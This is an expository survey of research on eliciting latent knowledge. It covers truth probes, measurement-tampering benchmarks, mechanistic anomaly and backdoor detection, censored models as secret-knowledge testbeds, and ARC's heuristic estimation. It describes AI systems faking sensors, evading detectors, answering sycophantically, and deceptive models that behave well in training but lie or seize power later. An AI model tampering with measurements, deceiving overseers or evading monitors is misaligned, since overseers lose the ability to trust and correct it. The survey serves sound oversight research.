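Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested stronger changes than swapping Alice for Bob on Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They trained a probe to identify factual answers, using general questions with nothing else in the prompt. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores reversed too, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

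Like Jayabahu, they added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the resulting probe no longer reversed under that prompt. During long role-plays, it also still worked on general science questions, but it failed on questions about the subject of the conversation. In one script, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By then, the probe ranked false answers to questions about chakras above true ones. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

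Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the model playing a role and don't think its underlying beliefs have changed. A clearly fictional story in the prompt had much less effect. Whether or not the beliefs changed, the reversal is a problem for an overseer. It appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factual answers became readable, and persisted in later layers, so an overseer couldn't avoid it by reading the middle layers. It was weaker in the model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in the one with 4 billion, so the problem grew with model size.

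*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar mixture on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they would like to hear, and a kind of lying the paper calls expectation-inverted. A probe trained on this last kind scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, well below chance. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction for truth exists in that model, but finding it required training examples of every kind of lie in the test.

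Mallen and colleagues' result still holds given these findings, but it is narrower than "independent of context" suggests. They found a direction that does not depend on which of two names is in the prompt.

### Reusing the test bed

Mallen and colleagues also showed that a detector of unusual internal activity could flag Bob's contexts with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) returned to this kind of detection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found dataset problems that also matter for probes.

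Every normal example contained "Alice" and every quirky one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name alone. The researchers replaced the pair with 16 names that cue normal answers and 16 that cue quirky ones, and tested the detectors on names not used to train them. Detection became harder, or stayed equally hard, on every dataset except modular addition. This shortcut is less of a problem for the truth probes, because the name alone does not give the answer to a question.

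The difficulty ratings are another problem. In Johnston and colleagues' version, more than 99 per cent of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and more than 99 per cent of the hard ones had the answer "false". In the questions about city populations, the easy ones with Alice-like names were all "true" and the hard ones all "false". A probe's AUROC for truth is undefined on those hard questions, because it needs examples of both classes. Johnston and colleagues had remade the splits, so the 2023 results may be less affected, but easy-to-hard figures for these two datasets deserve suspicion.

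Some models also failed to learn the quirk. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on three of the datasets, and Mistral 7B failed on two. These cases can't test whether a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one on cue, because the model never learned to do so.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a specific fact instead of a whole rule. Three families of models learned to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One, for example, gives replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. Prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the opening words of a text and lets the model continue, were the most effective ways of getting the secret out. The models and code are public. The task is closer to concealment than Bob's rules are, but the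 researchers still chose and planted the secrets.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent paper to report better results on the quirky models, but it is not reliable. It describes a three-stage method that finds features of the network connected with the right answer, checks that they influence the output, and then strengthens them. It reports an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent over three benchmarks, one of them based on the quirky models, against 78.5 per cent for CCS. But the six results in its table average 83.4 per cent for the new method and 74.0 per cent for CCS. It also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues, though Burns and colleagues introduced it.

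A worse flaw than the arithmetic is that the algorithm takes the correct answer as an input. It selects features that make that answer more likely and adds them to the activations, so the model's output moves towards the answer that the researchers supplied. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is still in the vault can't run the procedure, because its first step requires the answer. Park and colleagues' figures don't measure how much a model will reveal to people who lack the answer.

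### A gap that nobody built for the test

The best of the newer test beds requires no fine-tuning by the experimenter. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give true ones, so they must contain the knowledge. The test consists of 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which the researchers extracted from an uncensored model and checked with another.

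The probes were trained on 306 pairs of texts that had nothing to do with China. Both texts in a pair contain the same reply from the model, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one reply follows an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes also worked on the censored answers. On the smaller of two models, with 8 billion parameters, they did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer as if another system had written it, and on the larger one they did worse. Asking the model worked nearly as well as using an uncensored judge, so the probes added speed more than accuracy.

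The transfer is good evidence that the truth remains readable in a model that a company trained to suppress it. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Casademunt and colleagues tried ten instructions and every layer and chose among them partly by performance on ten censored questions. An overseer with no known lies to tune on could not choose this way.

The study also directly tests whether lessons from planted secrets carry over to censored models. Earlier work on planted secrets had reported success with a prefill attack in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation. On the censored models, this attack made the answers less honest than they were with no intervention. Prefilling the model's own side of the conversation helped, as it had with planted secrets.

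Fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics worked best on the smaller model. Over ten attempts per question, it raised the share of facts the model revealed from 26 to 73 per cent. No technique removed the false answers entirely.

### The breaker's reply

ARC's breaker would accept all of these measurements but argue that the quirky models differ from the predictor in the vault in every respect that makes the problem hard.

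The models learned their facts from text that people wrote, so the probe may again have found a well-informed person's opinion. The experiment shows only that the probe doesn't follow Bob, who is poorly informed. Experimenters can answer that arithmetic takes more than recall, since a model can judge a sum that appears in no text. In one version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt never states the bit, and the model has to infer it by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. A probe trained on ally and rival rounds could read a stated bit by layer 4. On the inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that the network had worked out the bit. But anybody who reads the prompt can work it out too. These results show that the probe reads more than memorised opinion, but they still don't rule out that it reads what a well-informed human would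 believe.

The breaker's next objection is that the experimenters installed the wrong answers themselves. Fine-tuning started from a finished model that already represented the truth, and the smallest change that satisfies the new training may be a switch near the output, triggered by Bob's name. The earlier layers, where the probes found the old representation, would then still hold it. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn the correct answers first and Bob's deviations afterwards. A predictor that had never been trained to report the truth might have no layer that holds such a representation. Casademunt and colleagues raise a similar worry that planted dishonesty in general may sit in one narrow place and therefore be easy to detect.

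Bob's rules may also be unusually shallow because they contradict so much else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning can implant beliefs that behave much like real knowledge, but that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world stay brittle. A false rule of arithmetic is surely brittle in this way. A subtler rule might change what the model represents as true, and the probe's output would then match that rule.

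The experimenters reply that planting the rule lets them know the right answer. Without it they would have to guess when a model knows more than its output reveals. Friedl and colleagues, in an otherwise theoretical paper, ask for this kind of model with hidden knowledge to test proposals. The censored models partly meet the objection, since nobody trained them to make a probe look good. But they too are finished models with suppression added afterwards, so we can't learn from them about a system that was never honest.

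Another objection is that the probe learns from easy questions whose labels are all correct, while ARC worries about people who make mistakes without noticing. The experimenters have a good reply, because ARC's argument holds even with perfect labels, and the quirky models test that case. Researchers can also add errors to the labels and measure how much worse the probe does.

The stronger version of the complaint is that Bob is too easy to rule out. Wherever his rule gives the wrong answer to an easy question, the correct label penalises a probe that has learned the rule. ARC's human simulator, by contrast, agrees with every label. In the quirky models, only the model's own output agrees with every label, because the probe never sees Bob's name in training. A closer test would give Bob a rule that is right on all the easy questions and wrong only on hard ones. The datasets already sort questions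 by difficulty, so this test could be built.

The hardest objection for the experimenters is that their tests use familiar human concepts, such as capitals, sums and the mood of a review. A model trained on human text probably represents these in roughly our terms. Under ontology mismatch, where the model's concepts differ from ours, there may be no single direction for a probe to find. Experimenters can reply that a method which fails on shared concepts is not worth trying on alien ones, and that the theorists are not ahead of them here, since Friedl and colleagues also leave ontology mismatch to future work. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence about the mismatched case. Fine-tuning a language model to answer wrongly changes its answers to human questions but not the concepts in which it learned those answers.

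## Sensor tampering as a benchmark, and detecting unusual causes

A probe can find the truth only if the model stores something close to the human concept the probe is looking for. In November 2022, Christiano proposed an approach without this requirement in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The overseers work out why the predictor normally predicts a picture of the diamond in the vault. When it predicts such a picture again, they check whether the same reason still accounts for it.

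### The normal reason for a picture of a diamond

The trainers start with situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In these situations, the predictor's output has a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from matching angles, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Some mechanism in the network's weights must produce this pattern. A simple predictor might represent objects that stay where they are unless something moves them. A more complex one might simulate atoms and predict a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

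Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The predicted picture is still steady, but the diamond's stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains it. It is steady because the fake reflects light in the same way. If he tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails because the camera no longer records light from the pedestal. ARC thinks it may be fundamentally impossible to steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

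This method doesn't require anyone to find the concept "diamond" inside the predictor. The trainers choose a pattern in the output, which they can see, and a set of situations they trust. The explanation can involve atoms or any other concepts the predictor uses, and no person needs to understand it. Ontology mismatch is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was for the builder's earlier proposals, but the overseers also learn less. An alarm shows only that the predictor reached its prediction in an unusual way, not what happened to the diamond.

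This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary input, whereas standard anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let f(x) measure how strongly the predictor expects a safe-looking diamond in situation x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted situations. For a new situation x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary across the trusted situations.

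The proposal depends on a definition of "reason", and researchers have not agreed on one. ARC has been trying to develop one, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model seems to act reasonably, but through anomalous internal mechanisms.

### False alarms

A real network probably has many reasons for predicting a steady picture, and the trainers may have failed to keep a few bad ones out of the trusted set. Suppose that in 95 per cent of the trusted cases the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9 per cent because a lock stopped the thief, and in 0.1 per cent because of tampering that the trainers missed. The trainers can't tell which reason is bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.5 per cent of the cases. In ARC's scheme, any set of reasons that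 covers at least 99.5 per cent of the cases is "plausibly good". Here, only the first two reasons together and all three together qualify.

For each new picture, the detector uses whichever plausibly good set explains it worst. If the lock saved the diamond, both sets explain the picture, so there is no alarm. If someone tampered with the camera, the set without tampering doesn't explain the picture, and the alarm goes off. But if the trainers can only say that bad reasons make up less than 5 per cent, then "nobody tried" and "tampering" together also count as a plausibly good set, since they cover 95.1 per cent. That set doesn't explain the picture with the lock, so the detector raises an alarm even though the defence was good.

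A worse false alarm arises when the trusted set contains no robberies. If the AI then stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason the detector has never seen, so the defence looks as suspicious as tampering. Christiano suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a clever defence, the camera and the plate both give good readings because the diamond is there. After a theft, the robber has to fool each sensor separately, so the nearest common cause of the two readings is the robber. A detector could look for that common cause, but whether this works depends on details of ARC's "explanations" that ARC had not settled, and ARC put the idea aside.

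Christiano wanted experiments alongside this theory. He thought it would be better for them to target anomaly detection than ELK directly, because the models of 2022 already posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard cases of ELK. In one of his toy examples, a robot pushes rocks around a grid before a robber wakes up, while two cameras and a pressure plate monitor a diamond. He expected ordinary training on labels to solve this example, since the human simulator would be no easier to learn there than the direct translator, but solving it by detecting unusual mechanisms would be a real test of that method.

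### Four datasets with measurements that can all be wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the vault problem into tasks that researchers can score. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted set, the measurements always agree with the truth. In the larger untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive although the outcome is bad, and the overseers don't know when. Roger and colleagues call these cases "fake positives".

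| Dataset | Measurements | How they can all be wrong | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code in which a protector and a robber act on a list that holds a diamond | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | A hard rock replaces the diamond, and new code fakes the shine and the printout | Code built only from actions that can't fake all three |
| Stories about an AI that has to make a profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transactions | The AI fakes the website, the calls and the records | Stories in very simple English, with no tampering |
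| Texts that GPT models rewrite if certain conditions hold | Whether the new text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Rules for other conditions add similar material | Conditions whose rules don't imitate these features |
| Programs with test cases | Whether each test passes | The program passes every test but is wrong | Programs of at most four lines |

In an example from the last dataset, a function should add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A program that ignores the second number and doubles the first passes both tests.

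The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements, including tampered ones. They then try to turn it into a truth detector without any true labels from the untrusted set. They score the detector by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. As a ceiling, they also train a probe with the true labels, which overseers would not have.

Probing for evidence of tampering works best on most of the datasets. If the shine test is positive and the hardness test is negative, something has interfered with the vault. The researchers train a probe to tell such mixed cases from trusted ones and hope that it also reacts when interference makes every sensor read positive. Another probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives differ more from the trusted ones than real positives do. A method called PACE removes the direction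 for "all measurements are positive" from the activations, then fits a probe on the trusted set.

Exclusion fine-tuning comes closest to Christiano's idea of a normal reason. Suppose the model computes one feature for "the diamond is there" and others for signs of tampering, and predicts a positive measurement if any of them is present. It also has a separate output for "all measurements are positive". The researchers train this output on the trusted examples and on untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement. On untrusted examples where all measurements are positive, they train only the individual predictions. The model can then learn to link the diamond feature to the separate output, but it is never trained to turn that output on for successful tampering.

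On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, the strangeness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good these results are. They write in one place that no technique comes close to the probe trained on true labels, and in another that four do. Their summary post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the more pessimistic assessment for the four datasets together.

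The other datasets were harder. On the stories, all three probing methods beat the simple baselines but stayed well below a nearly perfect ceiling. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly there, and probes fitted on the trusted set alone tended to rank fakes above real successes. On the rewritten texts, the probe for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling. On the programs, no method clearly beat the baselines.

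Even the success of exclusion fine-tuning on the diamonds may have little to do with the reasoning behind it. When the researchers left out the training on all-positive untrusted examples, the score was 0.90, about the same as before. Replacing Python keywords and common words with random letters also barely changed the scores, so the detectors probably relied little on what the models knew about code. The "true" outcomes in the stories are also less reliable than they sound, since both they and the measurements are GPT-4's answers to questions about the story.

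One variant of the stories produced something very like a human simulator. The researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would agree and whether there would be signs of tampering. The best probe failed on this variant, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering instead of whether there was tampering. The two questions have the same answer in the probe's training examples and differ exactly when the tampering succeeds. Training the whole model from scratch to detect such evidence worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

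### Bob as an anomaly

The quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob, allow a different test. Here the detector sees only Alice's easy questions and has to notice when the model switches to Bob's way of answering. Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and collected the probes' outputs for each question in a list x. They then measured how far the list was from the usual ones:

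d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average list for Alice's easy questions, and Σ describes how the entries vary and move together. With a single probe, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the probe's output averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of 4 has a distance of 4. This detector flagged Bob with an AUROC of 0.95 on hard questions from both characters.

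The same method did significantly worse when varied names replaced the two fixed ones, so the research group EleutherAI tried many other methods on Mistral 7B. The best detector that used only trusted examples averaged 0.87, and the best one that could also use the unlabelled test examples averaged 0.94. Scores were almost perfect on several datasets but unreliable on the science and sentiment questions. In a side experiment, the distance method detected manipulated images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

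In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their average AUROCs, with the last three rows averaged over the detectors they tried.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance method, trusted examples only | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Best method that also uses unlabelled test examples | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
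| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the last two datasets, so there was an anomaly to detect, but the detectors still performed at chance on average. Llama is the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and an earlier experiment by other researchers found anomalies easier to detect in larger models.

Combining several detectors doesn't help much. Scores from two detectors based on activations had a correlation of 0.97, and a third, using a different description of the same activations, reached 0.99. A detector based on estimates of how each part of the network affects the answer was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with the activations did not improve the results.

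Johnston and colleagues match each kind of detector to a kind of use. If overseers can tolerate some misbehaviour, they can collect examples, including unlabelled ones, and improve the detector as they go. If one failure would be a disaster, the detector must catch the first anomaly after training only on trusted examples. They think the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. They also warn that performance could fall to chance on a real task.

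### Ever harder benchmarks

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (early 2024), Erik Jenner and several collaborators set out a research programme aimed at better tests. They want to build benchmarks of increasing difficulty and methods that do well on them, as in much of machine learning, rather than first look for a principled definition of "reasons", as ARC does. Each task consists of a network, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted ones. The detector may see untrusted inputs, but not labels showing which are anomalous.

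Jenner and colleagues see this work as a complement to ARC's. If ARC's theory produces a usable algorithm, the benchmarks will let researchers test it against strong rival methods. The programme includes harder tampering tasks that researchers have good reason to think solvable, tests in which someone trains a model to evade the detector, and a search for better stand-ins for a model that behaves well until it can seize power. Most benchmarks train the model to misbehave on cue, whereas this kind of model would misbehave without ever having done so in training. Some defences against planted misbehaviour, such as further training on trusted examples, would make little sense for it, because the trusted examples are its normal training data.

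They also raise objections to their own programme. Every benchmark with known answers may be a poor stand-in for the real problem, and this may be hard to check. Researchers may also tune their methods to the quirks of the benchmarks. They hope that a method that does well on many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, is less likely to be exploiting the quirks of one.

It can even be unclear which examples are anomalous. A commenter suggested using prompts with an optimised string that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. When the sum is 50 + 60, the answer is clearly abnormal. When it is 100 + 70, the model may be following the string or adding correctly. Jenner conceded in reply that it might be hard to know how much the model is relying on the unusual mechanism.

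By 2026, scores for detecting planted misbehaviour were much higher. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on a new input, using the model's own answer as the label. If the losses rise and fall together, the same parts of the network probably produce both answers. If they don't, no trusted example accounts for the new answer, and the detector raises an alarm.

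On language models, the method's AUROC stayed above 0.98 across several types of backdoor. On image models, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, against 0.83 for the next best. It also worked on models that attackers had altered to hide a backdoor from detectors that read activations. This is strong evidence against the worry that such detectors can learn only one kind of disguise, but an attacker who knew about the method might devise a disguise against it.

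Keenan and colleagues also argue that it works because a hidden mechanism must use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour. Otherwise the mechanism would damage the model's ordinary performance and people would notice. This is convincing for a backdoor that someone adds to a working model, but less so for the deceptive model that worried Christiano, which answers accurately in training only to survive and lies once lying benefits it. Such a model would use the same knowledge and planning for its honest answers as for its lies. Christiano hoped that a detector could still separate them, because the honest answers depend on what the model believes while the lies depend on its strategy, but a backdoor benchmark doesn't test that.

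### What a score is worth to someone who wants a guarantee

Even a bad score needs careful interpretation. On the stories, the probe trained on true labels was nearly perfect, so the information was in the network and exclusion fine-tuning failed to extract it. This is a counterexample to any claim that the method always works. On the programs, the model could barely predict the tests or the truth, so a poor score may only mean that the model had little knowledge to elicit. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods or their datasets caused the poor results on the programs.

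A more basic limitation is that a detector with a good score can still fail against a planner that considers many options. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues set an alarm threshold without using true labels, aiming to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. The best probe let through 3.8 per cent. If a planner considers 1,000 ways of faking the measurements, and each has a 3.8 per cent chance of escaping detection, about 38 will get through, and the planner needs only one. The actual risk could be higher or lower, because a planner doesn't choose at random and the experiments applied no pressure to evade detection.

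Whether 38 is too many depends on how much damage one fake can do. If the damage is small, the overseers can learn from each fake they discover and train the AI to produce fewer. Roger and colleagues have this use in mind. They think a good tampering detector would solve "average-case narrow ELK" in nearly all cases, meaning that overseers would usually get correct answers to concrete questions about short-term outcomes. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that tampering detection is more likely to be solvable than the general problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, but neither claim is about the worst case.

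Roger and colleagues hope that failed attempts at tampering leave traces that make detection possible, such as one hacked camera that contradicts another. Their diamond and story datasets have this property built in, but their rewritten texts and programs don't, and the scores are noticeably worse on those two. A breaker would propose a kind of tampering that leaves no trace even when it fails, and Roger and colleagues accept that this may exist. A high score on the diamonds shows how well the builder's method uses the traces, but not whether a stronger AI will leave any.

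Christiano described an experiment closer to the worst case, in which the defender must commit to a way of detecting backdoors before an attacker decides how to insert one. If defenders reliably won, he would regard it as meaningful evidence that researchers can tell different mechanisms in a network apart. Because the attacker takes over part of the breaker's role, a win is stronger evidence than the same score on a fixed list of known attacks. The experiment still tests only the attacks that people manage to build.

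### Describing a better evaluator

Detection methods leave the faulty measurements in place and aim to catch the cases they get wrong. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead include in each training prompt a description of the evaluator and how good it is. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has met, hoping it will answer as that evaluator would want. In ELK terms, they accept that the model may learn to satisfy the evaluator, and try to change which evaluator it satisfies.

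They tried this in two small experiments. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing labelled with its progressive or conservative slant, then asked the model for writing that would suit an unbiased judge. An automated grader rated 64.8 per cent of its pairs of answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels. The original model scored 82 per cent before any of this training, so the labels prevented about half of the drop.

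In the other experiment, Qwen2.5 7B judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s was the evaluator's "suggestibility", given in the prompt as a percentage. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The model accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers without labels and 21.6 per cent with them. But six of the nine training runs succeeded and three stayed sycophantic, so the average is not typical of either group.

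The rewards make this easier than ELK. In half of the training range, s is below 1, so rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it. The model therefore sees many evaluators who reward the truth, and the test evaluator is a stricter version of them. In training without labels, s averages 1, so accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earn the same reward on average, which is probably why that model stayed about as sycophantic as it was at the start. In the vault, by contrast, no evaluator in training can reward the truth about a photograph that nobody has noticed.

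Harris and colleagues also question how the model will interpret a description of an ideal evaluator. The model may use the description to guess which real people or programs will judge its answer, and ignore it if it fits none of them. They expect the model to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but are uncertain. A vault owner who describes an evaluator that can see behind the camera is therefore relying on the model to tailor its answer to an evaluator that has never graded it.

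## ARC's later work on estimating how a network behaves

Christiano and colleagues forecast in 2021 that they would make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022. By then, ARC had Christiano's proposal to detect unusual causes, but no training method that met its own standard. ARC has since worked mainly on the theory of explanations that the proposal needs, and has largely stopped designing reporters.

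In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls that ELK made sense as philosophy but that they had trouble seeing which experiments on current models would follow from it. By then ARC had organised its work around a conjecture about estimating what networks do, parts of which can be tested on a computer.

### Estimates that a later argument can revise

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of whatever produces it. It is less certain than a proof because it fills gaps with plausible assumptions, and later arguments can correct it. The usual assumption is that two things are independent until someone points out a connection. ARC developed the idea in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

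*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a circuit that takes three random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both conditions depend on x₂, so their covariance is 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives the correct probability, 1/8.

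ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic, and contrasts them with sampling, which averages the network's outputs on random inputs. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output over all 30-bit strings is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 strings tested. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2³⁰, about one ten-millionth, because it includes the 100 observed outputs but does not yet have an argument that the network also outputs 1 on other strings. This seems unreasonable if the network always outputs 1. ARC responds that a short explanation of that fact must then exist, and that an estimator given the explanation would also return 1.

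In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets behind this work. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He expects that if simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, physicists will eventually work out why, and that neural networks are more complicated but not fundamentally different. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like gradient descent could find explanations for what gradient descent has produced. He thinks the first bet is very likely true and the second is less than 50% likely.

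### One failure in a billion

Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, and its developers test it on a million random inputs. They have about a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. From a clean test, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. If the model receives a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day.

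Low-probability estimation tries to find such rates without waiting for a failure. It uses a catastrophe detector C, a program that returns 1 if the model's output is disastrous and 0 if it isn't. The quantity to estimate is the probability that C returns 1 on a random input. Suppose an analysis of the model and the detector shows that C returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold together, each of them on one input in a thousand. The probability of disaster is then

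p₁ · p₂ · p₃ = 10⁻³ · 10⁻³ · 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

A million samples are now enough. Each condition occurs about 1,000 times, which gives its rate to within about 3 per cent and the product to within about 5 per cent. Neyman and colleagues use the same construction with conditions of one in a million each, where about three million samples are enough instead of 10¹⁸. The method relies on the conditions being independent. In the first example, if the third condition held whenever the first two did, the true rate would be one in a million, a thousand times the estimate.

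Developers could also train the model to lower the estimate. Ordinary training on the million clean samples would do nothing about the disaster, because no sample contains one and so the loss gives no direction for reducing the risk. But the product's slope with respect to p₁ is p₂ · p₃, so training on the estimate can lower p₁ even though nobody has seen the three conditions together. Cutting p₁ from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 would cut the rate of disaster to one in 100 billion. In the full scheme, a second process searches for kinds of input on which the estimate is high, and the developers train the model to lower it there too.

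ARC first tried such estimates on small language models. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), the announcement of ARC's first empirical paper, describes the task as estimating how often a particular, very unlikely token is a model's top choice for the next token. The paper compared two families of methods. Importance sampling tests inputs on which the event is more common and then corrects for having chosen them. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's theory, fits a simple distribution to the model's activations and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often the event occurs. Methods that use the model's internals beat plain sampling, according to the summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, but activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling.

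### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted random sampling as its first benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. ARC's 2026 overview of its research states the matching sampling principle in an average-case form, which holds that for any architecture and any required precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture.

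Let f be a network with randomly chosen weights. Running it on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of Var(f)/N, where Var(f) measures how much the output varies from input to input. An estimator G, with about as much computing time as N runs take, has to satisfy

average of (G − true mean of f)² ≤ (1/N) · average of Var(f),

where both averages are over the random choice of weights. With time for 10,000 runs, for example, the typical error may be at most 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation.

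The 2025 version was more demanding because it covered every setting of the weights, but it let the estimator use an explanation about as long as the weights. That explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, Neyman and colleagues required accurate answers to randomly chosen questions about the network, with too many possible questions to write down all the answers in advance. They also proposed a practical version in which an algorithm builds the explanation while tracking the network's training. The versions differ in what they average over.

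| | Which networks | Which questions | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's standard for ELK, 2021 | Every plausible one | Every clear question the model can answer | Labels for easy questions |
| Principle of 2025 | Every one | Random ones, on average | The best short explanation that exists |
| Practical version of 2025 | Those that a training method yields, on average | Random ones, on average | An explanation built during training |
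| Wording of 2026 | Random ones, on average | A quantity such as the mean output | None |

The owner of the vault needs a good answer to one particular question about one particular network, and none of the later versions guarantees that. The 2026 wording is the weakest in this respect, because it concerns networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no knowledge to elicit. ARC hopes to extend this work to trained networks by describing each one as a typical draw from a more structured distribution.

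The principle may seem implausible, because sampling can pick up effects that nobody understands. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs, while a simple heuristic argument gives 50. About 10,000 samples reveal the difference, but a mechanistic estimator has to find a reason for it. Perhaps some parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the example with x₂. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits of the input matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Using that fact, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work.

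"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC says its views about which methods count as mechanistic are firm enough to guide its research, but an outsider who wants to refute the principle has to accept ARC's judgement of which methods count.

### Tests on random networks

The strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The task is to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. The weights are random and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

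A single unit illustrates how to estimate a network's average output without running it. Many networks use the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a unit's input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues carry such calculations through the whole network, layer by layer. They track the mean of each unit, then how pairs of units vary together, then higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. For a network of width n, the theory predicts that tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink as 1/nᴷ.

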